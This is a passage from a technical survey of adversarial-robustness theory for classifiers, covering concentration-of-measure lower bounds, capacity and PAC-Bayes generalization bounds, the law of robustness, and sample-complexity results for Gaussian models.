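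*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gave the first polynomial-time attack for product distributions under Hamming distance. The attack works only if the ordinary error is well above 1/√n, which is 1% for strings of 10,000 bits. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) removed this restriction. For ordinary error p, its algorithm starts from a random input and, with probability at least 1 − γ, finds a misclassified input by changing on the order of √( n · ln(1/(pγ)) ) symbols. This number of changes matches the existence result up to a constant factor, and the algorithm runs in time polynomial in n, 1/p and 1/γ.

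The algorithm goes through the string from left to right. At each position it estimates the chance that the string would end up in the error region if all later symbols were random.

1. If some value of the current symbol would multiply this chance by at least a factor e^λ, the algorithm chooses the value that raises it most.
2. If the current value would divide the chance by at least e^λ, the algorithm again switches to the best value.
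3. Otherwise it leaves the symbol alone.

The chance starts at p. It never falls to zero, because a large drop triggers a correction, so it ends at 1 and the final string is an error. Each change raises the logarithm of the chance by at least λ, while each unchanged symbol lowers it by at most λ²/2 on average. The logarithm rises by ln(1/p) in total, so with the best choice of λ the mean number of changes is at most √(2n · ln(1/p)). For 10,000 bits and 1% error, this bound is 304, twice the upper bound of 152 on the mean distance to the nearest error.

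This calculation assumes that the chances are known exactly. In practice the algorithm estimates them from random completions of the string, and these estimates are unreliable when the chance is tiny. Etesami and colleagues therefore make the algorithm stop when the chance falls below a threshold, and prove that this rarely happens. They also show that any efficient algorithm must test strings far from the input, even to find an error nearby, which is why random completions are useful.

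The adversary must be able to draw random inputs and check whether any given input is an error, which requires its true label. Etesami and colleagues extend the method to Gaussian inputs under the ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates), and they state that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice. Computational hardness might therefore still protect classifiers under other distributions and distances. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) explores this possibility with a definition borrowed from cryptography, in which a learner is robust if no adversary from a given class, such as those limited to polynomial time, can win an attack game much more often than some base rate.

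### Images from a smooth generator

Natural images are not a product distribution, and no one has a formula for their density. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that a generator g produces each image as x = g(z), where z is a standard Gaussian vector. Generative neural networks make images this way. The key assumption is that g is smooth. In the simplest version, g stretches distances by at most a factor L, so that ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖.

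The smoothness carries the Gaussian lemma from the space of z into the space of images. For each label i, consider the Gaussian vectors whose images get any *other* label. Expanding this set by ε/L captures, by the lemma, a large share of the vectors with label i. Each captured vector z has a z′ within ε/L whose image the classifier labels differently, and the two images are at most ε apart. Adding up over all labels gives a lower bound on instability. If no label has probability above one half,

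I_ε(f) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp( −ε²/(2L²) ).

At ε = 2L this is 83%. A typical Gaussian vector with 100 coordinates has length 10, so if g roughly preserves lengths and L is 1, the perturbation is a fifth of the image's length.

The full theorem, before this simplification, is exact when g stretches every distance by exactly L and the classifier splits the Gaussian space into two half-spaces. Instability at ε = 2L is then 95%. Other shapes can be much less stable. Fawzi and colleagues consider a checkerboard that divides the Gaussian space into unit cubes with alternating labels. With 100 coordinates, moving z by 0.05 is enough to change the label of at least 99% of points, compared with 4% for the half-spaces. The bound on instability also rises with the number of labels. At ε = L, it is 68% for two equally likely labels and 89% for ten.

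The proof extends to two classifiers, which helps explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. Expanding the set of vectors whose images neither classifier labels i shows that a single perturbation can change both answers. If the two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction q of images, and no label has probability above 1/2 − q, the guarantee falls by only 2q. Two classifiers with 2.5% error each disagree on at most 5% of images, so at ε = 2L, a single perturbation can change both answers for at least 73% of images.

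To get numbers for real data, Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with 100 Gaussian coordinates on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and estimated the generators' smoothness. Their bound gives a perturbation size large enough to change the label of at least a quarter of the images under any classifier. The table compares this size with the sizes an attack needed on trained networks, all as percentages of a typical image's length. One column covers only perturbations that lead to another generated image, and the next covers any perturbation.

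| Dataset and network | Ordinary error | Bound for any classifier | Found, generated images only | Found, any perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet (2 layers) | 11% | 36% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 36% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 10% | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16% | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The networks are at least ten times more fragile than the bound requires, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 network is 500 times more fragile under unrestricted perturbations. A stronger attack would widen the gap. Part of the gap comes from the smoothness estimate, which has to allow for the places where the generator stretches most. When Fawzi and colleagues measured perturbations of z instead of the image, so that smoothness played no role, the bound was only about two and a half times the measured value on SVHN and four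 to six times on CIFAR-10.

The last two columns need not differ by more than a factor of two, because any classifier can be modified to replace its input with the nearest generated image before assigning a label. By the triangle inequality, the shortest unrestricted perturbation that changes the modified classifier's label is at least half as long as the shortest one that also produces another generated image. The adversarially trained network and ResNet-101 come much closer to this ratio than the others.

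### A transport-cost inequality

For distributions on curved surfaces or with irregular densities, there may be no known family of sets that grows least. *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) replaces isoperimetry with a condition on how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another.

The cost is W₂(ν, μ), the Wasserstein distance. A coupling pairs a random point from ν with a random point from μ, and W₂ is the smallest root-mean-square distance between the paired points that any coupling can achieve. The condition compares it with the relative entropy KL(ν‖μ), the mean under ν of the logarithm of the density ratio ν/μ. A distribution μ satisfies the transport-cost inequality with noise level σ if, for every distribution ν with a density relative to μ,

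W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ · √( 2 · KL(ν‖μ) ).

In other words, reweighting μ moderately never moves its mass very far. This fails for a distribution with two distant clusters, because giving one cluster slightly more weight barely changes the entropy but moves mass across the gap.

The growth of sets follows in a few lines, by an argument that goes back to Marton. Let μ_A be the distribution μ restricted to a set A. Its density relative to μ is 1/μ(A) on A, so its relative entropy is ln(1/μ(A)). Let B be the set of points further than ε from A. Moving mass from A to B costs at least ε, and we can bound that cost by going through μ on the way:

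ε ≤ W₂(μ_A, μ) + W₂(μ, μ_B) ≤ σ√( 2 ln(1/μ(A)) ) + σ√( 2 ln(1/μ(B)) ).

If ε is large and A is not too small, B must therefore be very small.

Dohmatob applies this to one class at a time, with A as the set of inputs to which the classifier gives any other label. The result therefore concerns robust error in the original-label sense. For a classifier that is wrong on a fraction e of the class, the critical radius is ε* = σ√(2 ln(1/e)). At any larger radius ε, the classifier still gets at most a fraction exp( −(ε − ε*)²/(2σ²) ) of the class right under attack. For e = 1%, ε* is about 3σ, and robust error reaches 50% by 4.2σ and 99% by 6.1σ. The exact radii for a Gaussian half-space are 2.3σ and 4.7σ, so the more general method gives a bound that is only a little looser.

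A Gaussian of any shape qualifies, with σ² as its largest variance, and so does the uniform distribution on a sphere, with σ about equal to the radius divided by √n. If μ qualifies, z is drawn from μ, and g stretches distances by at most a factor of L, then the distribution of g(z) qualifies with Lσ in place of σ, so the generator model of Fawzi and colleagues also qualifies.

Dohmatob also states a version for ℓ∞ perturbations, in which the critical radius shrinks by a further factor of √n. That version cannot hold in general. Suppose the class is a standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions and the classifier errs only when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33. The stated critical radius is 0.03, so almost no input should be safe at ε = 0.1. But the adversary can move the first coordinate by only 0.1, which raises the error from 1% to 1.3%. In one of the paper's experiments, on MNIST, a network's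 robust accuracy fell slowly and then steeply as ε grew. But all the experiments use ℓ∞ perturbations, so they are weak evidence for the theorem that does hold.

### What the argument takes for granted

The error-region theorems exempt classifiers with no ordinary error, but this exception covers few classifiers that learn from random examples. Talagrand's inequality allows half of all 10,000-bit strings to be safe against 2,500 flips only if the error rate is below about 10⁻²⁷¹, which is too low for testing to confirm. A classifier could reach such a rate only by having the right rule, such as the length check for the concentric spheres.

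A more serious limitation is that the general theorem requires a concentrated distribution, and the concentric spheres as a whole are not concentrated. Half of the data lies on the inner sphere, and expanding that sphere by less than 0.3 captures no more data, so α stays at one half and the theorem gives no useful bound. It works for this dataset only if we apply it to each sphere separately. If image classes are also well separated, concentration within a class constrains a classifier that makes errors on that class, but does not rule out a robust classifier.

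On 10,000-bit strings, a 1% error region comes within reach of half of the inputs at a radius of 231 flips. This radius is small compared with the 5,000 bits by which random strings differ, but when the two classes are equal in size, it lets the adversary change the true label of almost any input. If the true label is 1 when more than half of the bits are ones, for example, an average string is only about 40 flips away from having a different true label. For any rule that divides the strings into two equal classes, Talagrand's inequality implies that at least 98% of strings lie within 231 flips of the opposite class.

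The proofs never use the labels, which is the main reason to doubt that concentration explains adversarial examples for images, where the perturbations of interest don't change the true label. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that any other undesirable event can replace the error region, and the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues also applies to the function that gives every image its correct label. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a very smooth generator with a very large number of Gaussian coordinates. With 100 coordinates, their bounds are loose enough to be consistent with such robustness.

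### Random convolutional networks

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) avoids assumptions about the data by fixing a single input and drawing the network's weights at random, as engineers do before training. The input has n positions with m channels each, and a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position. The network outputs a number whose sign is the label.

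The proof uses the rotations of m-dimensional space, one of the Lévy families listed by Mahloujifar and colleagues. Rotation does not change the distribution of the random first-layer weights, so rotating the channels in the same way at every position does not change the distribution of the network's output. Drawing a random network is therefore equivalent to fixing a network and rotating the input at random. If the activation functions are odd, meaning σ(−t) = −σ(t), and m is even, the output is at least zero for at least half of the rotations and at most zero for at least half. By the isoperimetric inequality for rotations, nearly every rotation is close to both sets, so nearly every rotated input is close to a change of sign.

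For any τ, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−τ²/32) the output is exactly zero or a perturbation of ℓ2 size at most

τ · ‖x‖_sp / √(m − 2)

changes its sign. Here ‖x‖_sp is the spectral norm of the input written as an m × n matrix. It is never larger than the input's length ‖x‖, and for typical inputs it is smaller by a factor of about √m or √n, whichever is less. Only the first layer has to be random and convolutional, and the later layers can have any width and depth. Daniely proves a weaker version for networks of fixed depth with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero.

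A probability of 99% requires τ of about 13. With 100 channels and at least as many positions, a typical input then needs a perturbation of about 13% of its length. The theorem does not cover colour images, because they have three channels and it requires an even number. Even without that requirement, the formula would give a perturbation several times the length of the input. Earlier work on random fully connected networks had shown that a single gradient step can find such perturbations, whereas Daniely's proof only establishes that they exist. The theorem also bounds instability rather than errors, and it applies to networks before training, when their labels are still arbitrary.

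## 2018 to 2026: upper bounds from the capacity of the classifier

Adversarial training can make a network robust on its training images without making it robust on new ones. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) gives the example of a CIFAR-10 network that withstood an attack on about 96% of its training images but only 47% of test images. This gap of 49 percentage points is much larger than the usual gap in ordinary error. Because the same network does well on one set of images and badly on another from the same distribution, the explanation has to involve learning, not just lower bounds that hold for every classifier. The usual starting point is the capacity of the class from which training picks a classifier.

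### Uniform convergence

If someone chooses a classifier before seeing the data, its robust error on the training examples is a good estimate of its true robust error. With n = 50,000 training examples, there is at most a 5% chance that the true error exceeds the estimate by more than 0.55 percentage points.

Training, however, picks the classifier after seeing the sample, and it may pick one that does well there by luck. A uniform convergence bound therefore covers every classifier in the class at once. For a class of N classifiers, the gap is at most √( ln(N/δ)/(2n) ) with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for both robust and ordinary error, since the proof only uses that each example counts as either a success or a failure. But counting classifiers gives very weak bounds. A network with p parameters, each stored in 32 bits, belongs to a class of 2³²ᵖ networks, and with 50,000 examples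 the bound on the gap exceeds 100% at about 4,500 parameters.

Better measures of capacity take into account that many classifiers behave almost identically. The covering number of a class at scale u is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within u of one of them. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match random noise. Give each training example zᵢ a random sign sᵢ, and let f(zᵢ) be the loss of a classifier on that example, between 0 and 1. Then

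Rad = the mean, over random signs, of max over f of (1/n) Σ sᵢ f(zᵢ),

and with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier in the class satisfies

mean loss on new data ≤ mean loss on the sample + 2·Rad + 3√( ln(2/δ)/(2n) ).

If the class can produce every pattern of zeros and ones, Rad is 1/2 and the bound is useless. Adversarial Rademacher complexity is the same quantity with each loss replaced by its largest value over the perturbation set.

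Most of these bounds use a ramp loss instead of a count of errors. The margin on an example is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. The ramp loss is 1 when the margin is zero or less, and it falls linearly to 0 at a margin of γ. It is never below the error count, so an upper bound on it is also an upper bound on robust error. The capacity measures in these bounds can account for the size of the weights, unlike the VC dimension, which also does not guarantee uniform convergence of robust error.

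### The adversary as a shift in the data

In *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018) treat the adversary as a change in the data distribution P. Their proof has four steps.

1. Fix a classifier, and let f(z) be its loss on an example z = (x, y). Move every example to its worst allowed perturbation and keep the label. This transport map turns P into a new distribution P′, and the ordinary loss on P′ equals the robust loss on P.
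2. No example moves further than ε, so the Wasserstein distance between P and P′ is at most ε. (This version uses the *mean* distance between paired points instead of the root mean square.) Because P′ depends on the classifier, Tu and colleagues replace it with the worst distribution in the whole ball of radius ε around P.
3. A duality theorem turns the search over distributions into a search for one number λ. The worst mean loss in the ball equals the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λε + E[φ(z)], where φ(z) is the largest value of f(z′) − λ·d(z, z′) over all z′, and d is the distance between examples. We can think of λ as a price per unit of distance, so that moving an example pays only if the extra loss exceeds the cost. The expectation is over P itself, so the training sample can estimate it.
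4. The functions φ form a class indexed by the classifier and the price. The covering numbers of the original class, together with the range of possible prices, limit its Rademacher complexity, and uniform convergence gives the result.

For losses between 0 and M, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

robust loss ≤ (1/n) Σ f(zᵢ) + λ⁺ε + 24C/√n + 12√π·Λ·diam/√n + M√( ln(1/δ)/(2n) ).

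C is the integral, over all scales, of the square root of the logarithm of the covering number. diam is the largest distance between two examples. Λ is the width of the range in which the best penalty per unit of distance can lie, and is at most M/ε. The first two terms, the ordinary training loss and λ⁺ε, depend on the particular classifier and the data. Here λ⁺ is the smallest penalty per unit of distance at which moving a training example never raises its loss by more than the penalty for the move. Tu and colleagues suggest training a classifier to minimize the sum of these two terms. Since λ⁺ is usually unknown, they propose replacing it with an upper bound multiplied by a tunable factor.

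The theorem needs a weak form of the Lipschitz condition. A function is L-Lipschitz if it never changes by more than L times the distance moved. The theorem only requires that, for each classifier and each example, there is a finite constant such that moving the example never raises the loss by more than that constant times the distance moved. The constant can differ between examples. If the loss is L-Lipschitz, λ⁺ is at most L.

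Tu and colleagues also bound the capacity term 24C/√n for a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·w·x). If ‖w‖₂ is at most W and ‖x‖₂ is at most r, the term is at most 144·W·r·√(D/n). For the 60,000 MNIST images (D = 784) and W·r = 1, this bound is 16.5, although the hinge loss cannot exceed 2 in this case. The bound for a Gaussian kernel of width 1 contains a constant larger than 10²⁰⁰⁰ at the same dimension. For neural networks, the bounds on both λ⁺ and the capacity term contain the product of the layers' spectral norms (the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector). The bound on the capacity term also grows with the width of the widest layer.

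Much of the looseness comes from the second step. The ball limits only the mean distance that examples move, while the adversary can't move any example further than ε. Suppose every example lies 10ε from the nearest misclassified point. Robust error is zero, but the ball includes a distribution in which 10% of the examples have moved 10ε, so the worst error in the ball is 10%. A ball that limited the greatest distance would add no looseness, but its worst-case loss would be the same as the robust loss.

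The ball also allows labels to change, counting each change as a distance of 1, although the adversary cannot change labels. For a support vector machine with ‖w‖₂ = 1 and a training example with y·w·x = 10, moving x raises the loss by at most 1 per unit of distance, but flipping the label raises it from 0 to 11. λ⁺ is therefore at least 11, so a confident correct answer makes the guarantee worse.

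The factor √D in the support vector machine bound does not come from the adversary. Without an adversary, the Rademacher complexity of the same class is at most W·r/√n, or 0.004 in the MNIST example. Tu and colleagues suspect that using Rademacher complexity could remove the factor. They say their bound can be loose mainly because it uses covering numbers and the worst case over the ball.

### Where the dimension enters for linear classifiers

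Yin and colleagues calculate the adversarial Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers directly. An ℓ∞ adversary can shift each coordinate by ε in the harmful direction, so the lowest value of y·w·x′ that it can reach is

y·w·x − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The adversary's effect on the score is thus a penalty that is the same for every example. Its correlation with random signs is the penalty times the mean of the signs, which is typically about 1/√n in size.

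What remains is how large the penalty can be. Suppose the class contains all weight vectors with ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, where ‖w‖ₚ = (Σ|wⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Then ‖w‖₁ can reach W·D^(1−1/p), when all weights have the same size. Yin and colleagues prove that

adversarial Rad ≤ Rad + εW·D^(1−1/p)/√n,

and that adversarial Rad is never smaller than Rad, nor smaller than a constant times the last term. Under an ℓ2 constraint on the weights (p = 2), the extra term contains √D. Under an ℓ1 constraint (p = 1), the dimension disappears from it. In their experiments on MNIST, an ℓ1 penalty on the weights narrowed the gap between robust error on the training sample and on new data, and the gap widened as the dimension grew.

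Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extend this to ℓᵣ perturbations for every r ≥ 1. Their extra term is

(εW/(2√n)) · max( D^(1−1/r−1/p), 1 ),

and their lower bound contains the same term divided by √2. The dimension therefore drops out exactly when 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1. For inputs with 3,072 coordinates, the last factor takes these values:

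| Constraint on the weights | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 55 | 3,072 |

For images, the factor of 55 mostly reflects the choice of units, so it is a weak explanation for poor robust generalization. If pixel values are typically about 0.5, an image has length 0.5√D, so the ordinary complexity under an ℓ2 constraint also grows like √D. At ε = 8/255, the extra term in the bound of Awasthi and colleagues adds less than 5% to it. Robust learning does require far more data than ordinary learning in particular Gaussian models, but these complexity bounds alone do not imply a gap of 49 points on images. The bounds also apply to the worst classifier in the class, which training need not choose.

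### Deep networks

Deep networks have no simple formula for the worst perturbation, and finding it can be a hard optimization problem. Yin and colleagues, and independently Khim and Loh, therefore used surrogate losses, which are easier to analyse and never lower than the robust loss. The resulting bounds limit robust error on new data in terms of the surrogate loss on the training sample, which can be much higher than the robust loss on that sample.

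Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, explain why the usual proof for networks fails under attack. The proof covers the possible outputs Wx of each layer in turn, treating the inputs x as fixed. But the adversary chooses the perturbation after seeing the whole network, so the inputs depend on the weights, including those of later layers.

Earlier solutions added extra factors to the bounds. A bound by Awasthi and colleagues for networks with one hidden layer contains a factor of roughly √(Dm), where m is the width of that layer. In 2022, Xiao and co-workers covered the weights, which added a factor of at least √m. That same year, Mustafa, Lei and Kloft instead covered the perturbation set with a fine grid. The number of grid points is exponential in D, so their bound has an extra factor of at least √D.

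The 2024 proof removes these factors with two ideas. One is a way to bound the difference between two networks' robust losses on the same example. At the worst perturbation for the network with the higher robust loss, that network's ordinary loss equals its robust loss, while the other network's ordinary loss is at most its own robust loss. The robust losses therefore differ by no more than the ordinary losses at this perturbed input.

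The other idea is a uniform cover, a finite set of weight matrices that works for all perturbed inputs at once. Suppose the absolute values of the entries of W add up to at most a. Maurey's lemma implies that W lies within a/√k of an average of k matrices, each with a single nonzero entry of size a. (The distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries.) For every input x, the outputs of W and this average differ by at most a‖x‖/√k, so the same average can be used whatever perturbation the adversary chooses. A layer with D inputs and m outputs has at most (2Dm)ᵏ such averages, so the bound on the logarithm of the covering number depends on the width and the dimension only through ln(2Dm).

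Let layer i have spectral norm at most sᵢ, and let the absolute values of its weights add up to at most aᵢ. For activation functions that do not stretch distances, robust error exceeds the share of training examples on which an attack can bring the margin down to γ or less by at most

( B̃/(γ√n) ) · (s₁ × … × s_L) · ( Σ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2) + √( ln(1/δ)/n ),

up to constants and logarithms. B̃ is the greatest length that a training input can have after perturbation. If we replace it with the greatest length before perturbation, this becomes a well-known bound on the ordinary gap, which Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved in 2017.

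For an ℓ∞ attack, B̃ exceeds the original length by at most ε√D. With pixel values around 0.5 and ε = 8/255, this is an increase of about 6%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that robust and ordinary generalization have nearly the same complexity. If so, the much larger gap in robust error must come from the margins and weight norms of adversarially trained networks, or from something these bounds don't capture.

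### Bounds below 100%

Error bounds built from weight norms are usually far above 100%, where they guarantee nothing. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) reports values above 10⁹ for VGG networks (a standard type of deep convolutional network) on CIFAR-10. The values are this large mainly because the bounds include the product of the layers' spectral norms, which covers the worst case where every layer stretches the same perturbation as much as it can.

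PAC-Bayes bounds can avoid this product by changing the classifier. A stochastic classifier draws new weights from a distribution Q, the posterior, each time it classifies an input. Its capacity is the relative entropy KL(Q‖Q₀), where the prior Q₀ is a distribution that the learner fixes without using the data that enter the bound. In a simple form, with probability at least 1 − δ,

mean error on new data ≤ mean error on the sample + √( (KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n) ).

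With 50,000 examples, δ = 5% and a relative entropy of 1,000, the gap is at most 10 percentage points, however many parameters the network has. If the prior and posterior are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ for every weight, the relative entropy is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². Keeping it small therefore requires a posterior close to the prior or a network that tolerates a lot of noise in its weights.

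Early robust versions of these bounds had a narrower scope. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) gives bounds for only three gradient-based attacks, so it does not cover an adversary who uses another method. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) covers weighted majority votes and tests the approach on decision trees. It bounds the loss on randomly drawn perturbations, which can miss the worst one.

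Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, report the first bounds on robust error below 100% for neural networks. They combine PAC-Bayes with randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues that certifies an ℓ2 radius around an input by classifying many noisy copies of it. For each draw of the weights, an example counts as a success only if the smoothed classifier is correct and its certified radius is at least ε. The fraction of examples that fail this test is never below the robust error, and random sampling can estimate it without finding the worst perturbation. The theorem then extends the result from the training sample to new data, allowing for sampling error.

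Mustafa and colleagues obtained bounds below 100% for an MNIST network with 4.8 million parameters and a CIFAR-10 network with 41 million. The bounds were only slightly higher than the certified error on held-out images. Training and certifying the CIFAR-10 network took about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

Smoothing matters because random weights alone make a classifier less robust. In a linear model, an ℓ2 adversary lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂, and adding noise to the weights tends to increase ‖w‖₂. Consistent with this, unsmoothed deterministic networks on CIFAR-10 had higher error under a gradient attack than the upper bounds guaranteed for the smoothed networks, even though an attack gives only a lower bound on robust error.

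The prior matters even more. On CIFAR-10, a prior fixed without any data led to a classifier no better than random guessing. The useful priors were trained on images, so much of the learning happened before the bound was applied. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) makes the same criticism of certificates for ordinary error, arguing that on CIFAR-10 the approach amounts to a more complicated way of splitting the data into a training and a test set. It is also hard to get a tighter certificate than a test set gives. With 95% confidence, the true robust error of a fixed smoothed classifier is at most 1.2 percentage points above its certified error on 10,000 held-out images, apart from the small uncertainty in the certification itself.

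More recent results do not extend these robust guarantees to ordinary deep networks. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) gives PAC-Bayes certificates under attack, but only for linear regression. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026), a preprint, claims a bound of 8.8% for a convolutional network with 4.2 million parameters, but on ordinary error rather than error under attack. The bound is about ten times the network's test error of 0.8%, while a classical PAC-Bayes bound gave 947%.

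Stability bounds depend on the training procedure instead of the whole class. If replacing one training example never changes the loss on any input by more than β, the expected gap between training and test loss is at most β. Standard proofs that gradient descent is stable assume a smooth loss. An adversary can make the loss non-smooth even for a linear model, because the penalty ε‖w‖₁ has a kink wherever a weight is zero. Mustafa and colleagues cite a 2021 stability analysis of adversarial training by Xing, Song and Cheng.

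### The law of robustness

The bounds so far favour classes with few parameters or small weights. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke proved that a *smooth* fit to noisy labels requires a large number of parameters. Suppose a class of functions has p parameters of reasonable size, and the inputs have length about 1 and a concentrated distribution, such as the uniform distribution on the sphere. Then any function in the class that fits the training labels more closely than the noise in them would allow has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

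√(nD/p),

up to logarithms and a factor that depends on how close the fit is.

The proof uses the same geometry as the lower bounds on robust error. By the isoperimetric inequality, an L-Lipschitz function on the sphere is within about L/√D of its mean at nearly every point. If L is small, the function is almost constant, and the chance that it matches n random ±1 labels well is at most about exp(−c·nD/L²) for some constant c. A class with p parameters behaves roughly like a finite class of exp(p) functions, apart from logarithms in the exponent. For one of them to match the labels, p must be at least of the order nD/L², which gives the bound on L.

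About n parameters are often enough to fit n labels, but the Lipschitz constant of such a fit is at least of order √D. A Lipschitz constant that does not grow with D requires about nD parameters, or 47 million for MNIST's 60,000 images of 784 pixels each. Many modern networks are therefore large enough to be smooth in this sense, but the law does not imply that training will make them smooth.

The law also does not give a lower bound on robust error, because a function with a high Lipschitz constant may change quickly only in places far from most inputs. The law does limit guarantees based on smoothness. A function with Lipschitz constant L that outputs +1 at a training input cannot change sign within a distance of 1/L of that input. If the function comes from a class with p parameters and fits noisy labels, this guaranteed radius is at most about √(p/(nD)).

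### Benign overfitting in vision transformers

Uniform convergence bounds are mostly uninformative for networks large enough to fit almost any labels. Such a network can fit its training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data, which is called benign overfitting. Earlier theorems showed that benign overfitting can also occur under adversarial training in linear classifiers and two-layer networks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for a simplified vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses attention to weight them.

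In their model, one patch of each image contains a signal, μ₊ for one class and μ₋ for the other. The two signals are perpendicular and have the same length ‖μ‖. All other patches are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, perpendicular to both signals. The network has one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer, and the adversary may move every patch by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε. The result depends on the signal-to-noise ratio SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√D), where D is now the number of coordinates in a patch.

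What the network learns depends on the radius:

- If ε is below about ‖μ‖/ln h, where h is the internal dimension of the attention layer, the attention learns to pick out the signal. This requires n·SNR² to be at least a constant.
- If ε is larger but still below a constant times ‖μ‖, the perturbations cancel the attention's learning. It keeps weighting all patches almost equally, and the network acts as a linear model. In this case n·SNR² must be at least of the order 1/τ, where τ is the target for the robust training loss.

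In both cases, with probability at least 1 − 1/D, the robust training loss falls to τ and robust error is at most

exp( −C·D·SNR²·(1 − ε/‖μ‖)² )

for some constant C. Since D·SNR² equals ‖μ‖²/σ², this is the same as exp( −C(‖μ‖ − ε)²/σ² ), which has the same form as the tail of the optimal robust error for two Gaussian classes.

This formula cannot hold for every ε up to ‖μ‖. The point halfway between the two signals is 0.71‖μ‖ from each. Once ε reaches that distance, the adversary can replace the signal patch in every image with the halfway point, which leaves no information about the label. Every classifier then has a robust error of at least one half, so the unspecified constant that limits ε must be below 0.71.

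The theorem also applies only to extremely high-dimensional data. Ignoring logarithms, h must be at least on the order of n²/τ², and D at least on the order of n²h/τ². If constants are also ignored, 100 training images and a target loss of 0.1 would require patches with 10¹² coordinates. The proof also requires a bounded number of patches, a small learning rate and small random starting weights. Zhang and colleagues report that experiments on synthetic data, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet agree with the predicted conditions, so the behaviour may extend well beyond the range the proof covers.

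The law of robustness does not apply to this model because the labels are always correct. The outcome can be different with noisy data. Hao and Zhang showed in 2024 that, for linear regression and a kernel model of wide networks, fitting noisy training data tends to produce functions with large Lipschitz constants and a high loss under attack.

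## 2018 to 2023: sample size and accuracy in Gaussian models

Proving that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning requires a lower bound on the error of every possible learner. Capacity bounds are upper bounds on how badly a robust classifier can generalize, and a loose upper bound is not enough for this proof. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved a suitable lower bound for two spherical Gaussian classes in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*.

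### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

The two classes are again Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, but the learner has to estimate μ from n labelled examples. There are D coordinates and μ has length √D, so a typical coordinate of μ is about 1 in size. The noise is much larger, with a standard deviation σ of the order of D^(1/4). The adversary may change every coordinate by up to ε.

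A linear classifier can be built from a single example (x, y) by using w = yx as its weights. These weights are μ plus noise about σ times as long as μ, so w is almost at right angles to μ, but the classifier still works on unperturbed inputs. Measured along w, the class centres lie about √D/σ from the decision boundary and the inputs scatter around them with standard deviation σ, so the error is about Φ(−√D/σ²). For σ = 0.65·D^(1/4), that is about 0.9% in any high dimension.

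The adversary lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, and nearly all of ‖w‖₁ comes from the noise. The signal w·μ is about D, while ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8σD, so a radius of 1.25/σ cancels the signal. Averaging yx over n examples shrinks the noise in w by a factor of √n. Schmidt and colleagues prove that if σ is at most a small constant times D^(1/4), then for any ε up to 1/4, on the order of ε²√D examples are enough to bring the averaged classifier's robust error down to 1%. One example is enough if ε is at most D^(−1/4)/4. They also prove that with fewer than about ε²√D/ln D examples, every learner has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/D)/2, which is hardly better than always giving the same answer.

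The formulas behind these theorems give the following values for D = 10¹⁰, σ = 206 and ε = 1/4, with the coordinates of μ drawn from a standard Gaussian.

| Labelled examples | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary error of about 0.9% |
| Up to 52 | Expected robust error of at least 49.5% for every learner |
| About 1,850 | Robust error of 1% with averaged weights |

A learner who knew μ would have almost no robust error at this radius, so the whole difficulty lies in estimating μ.

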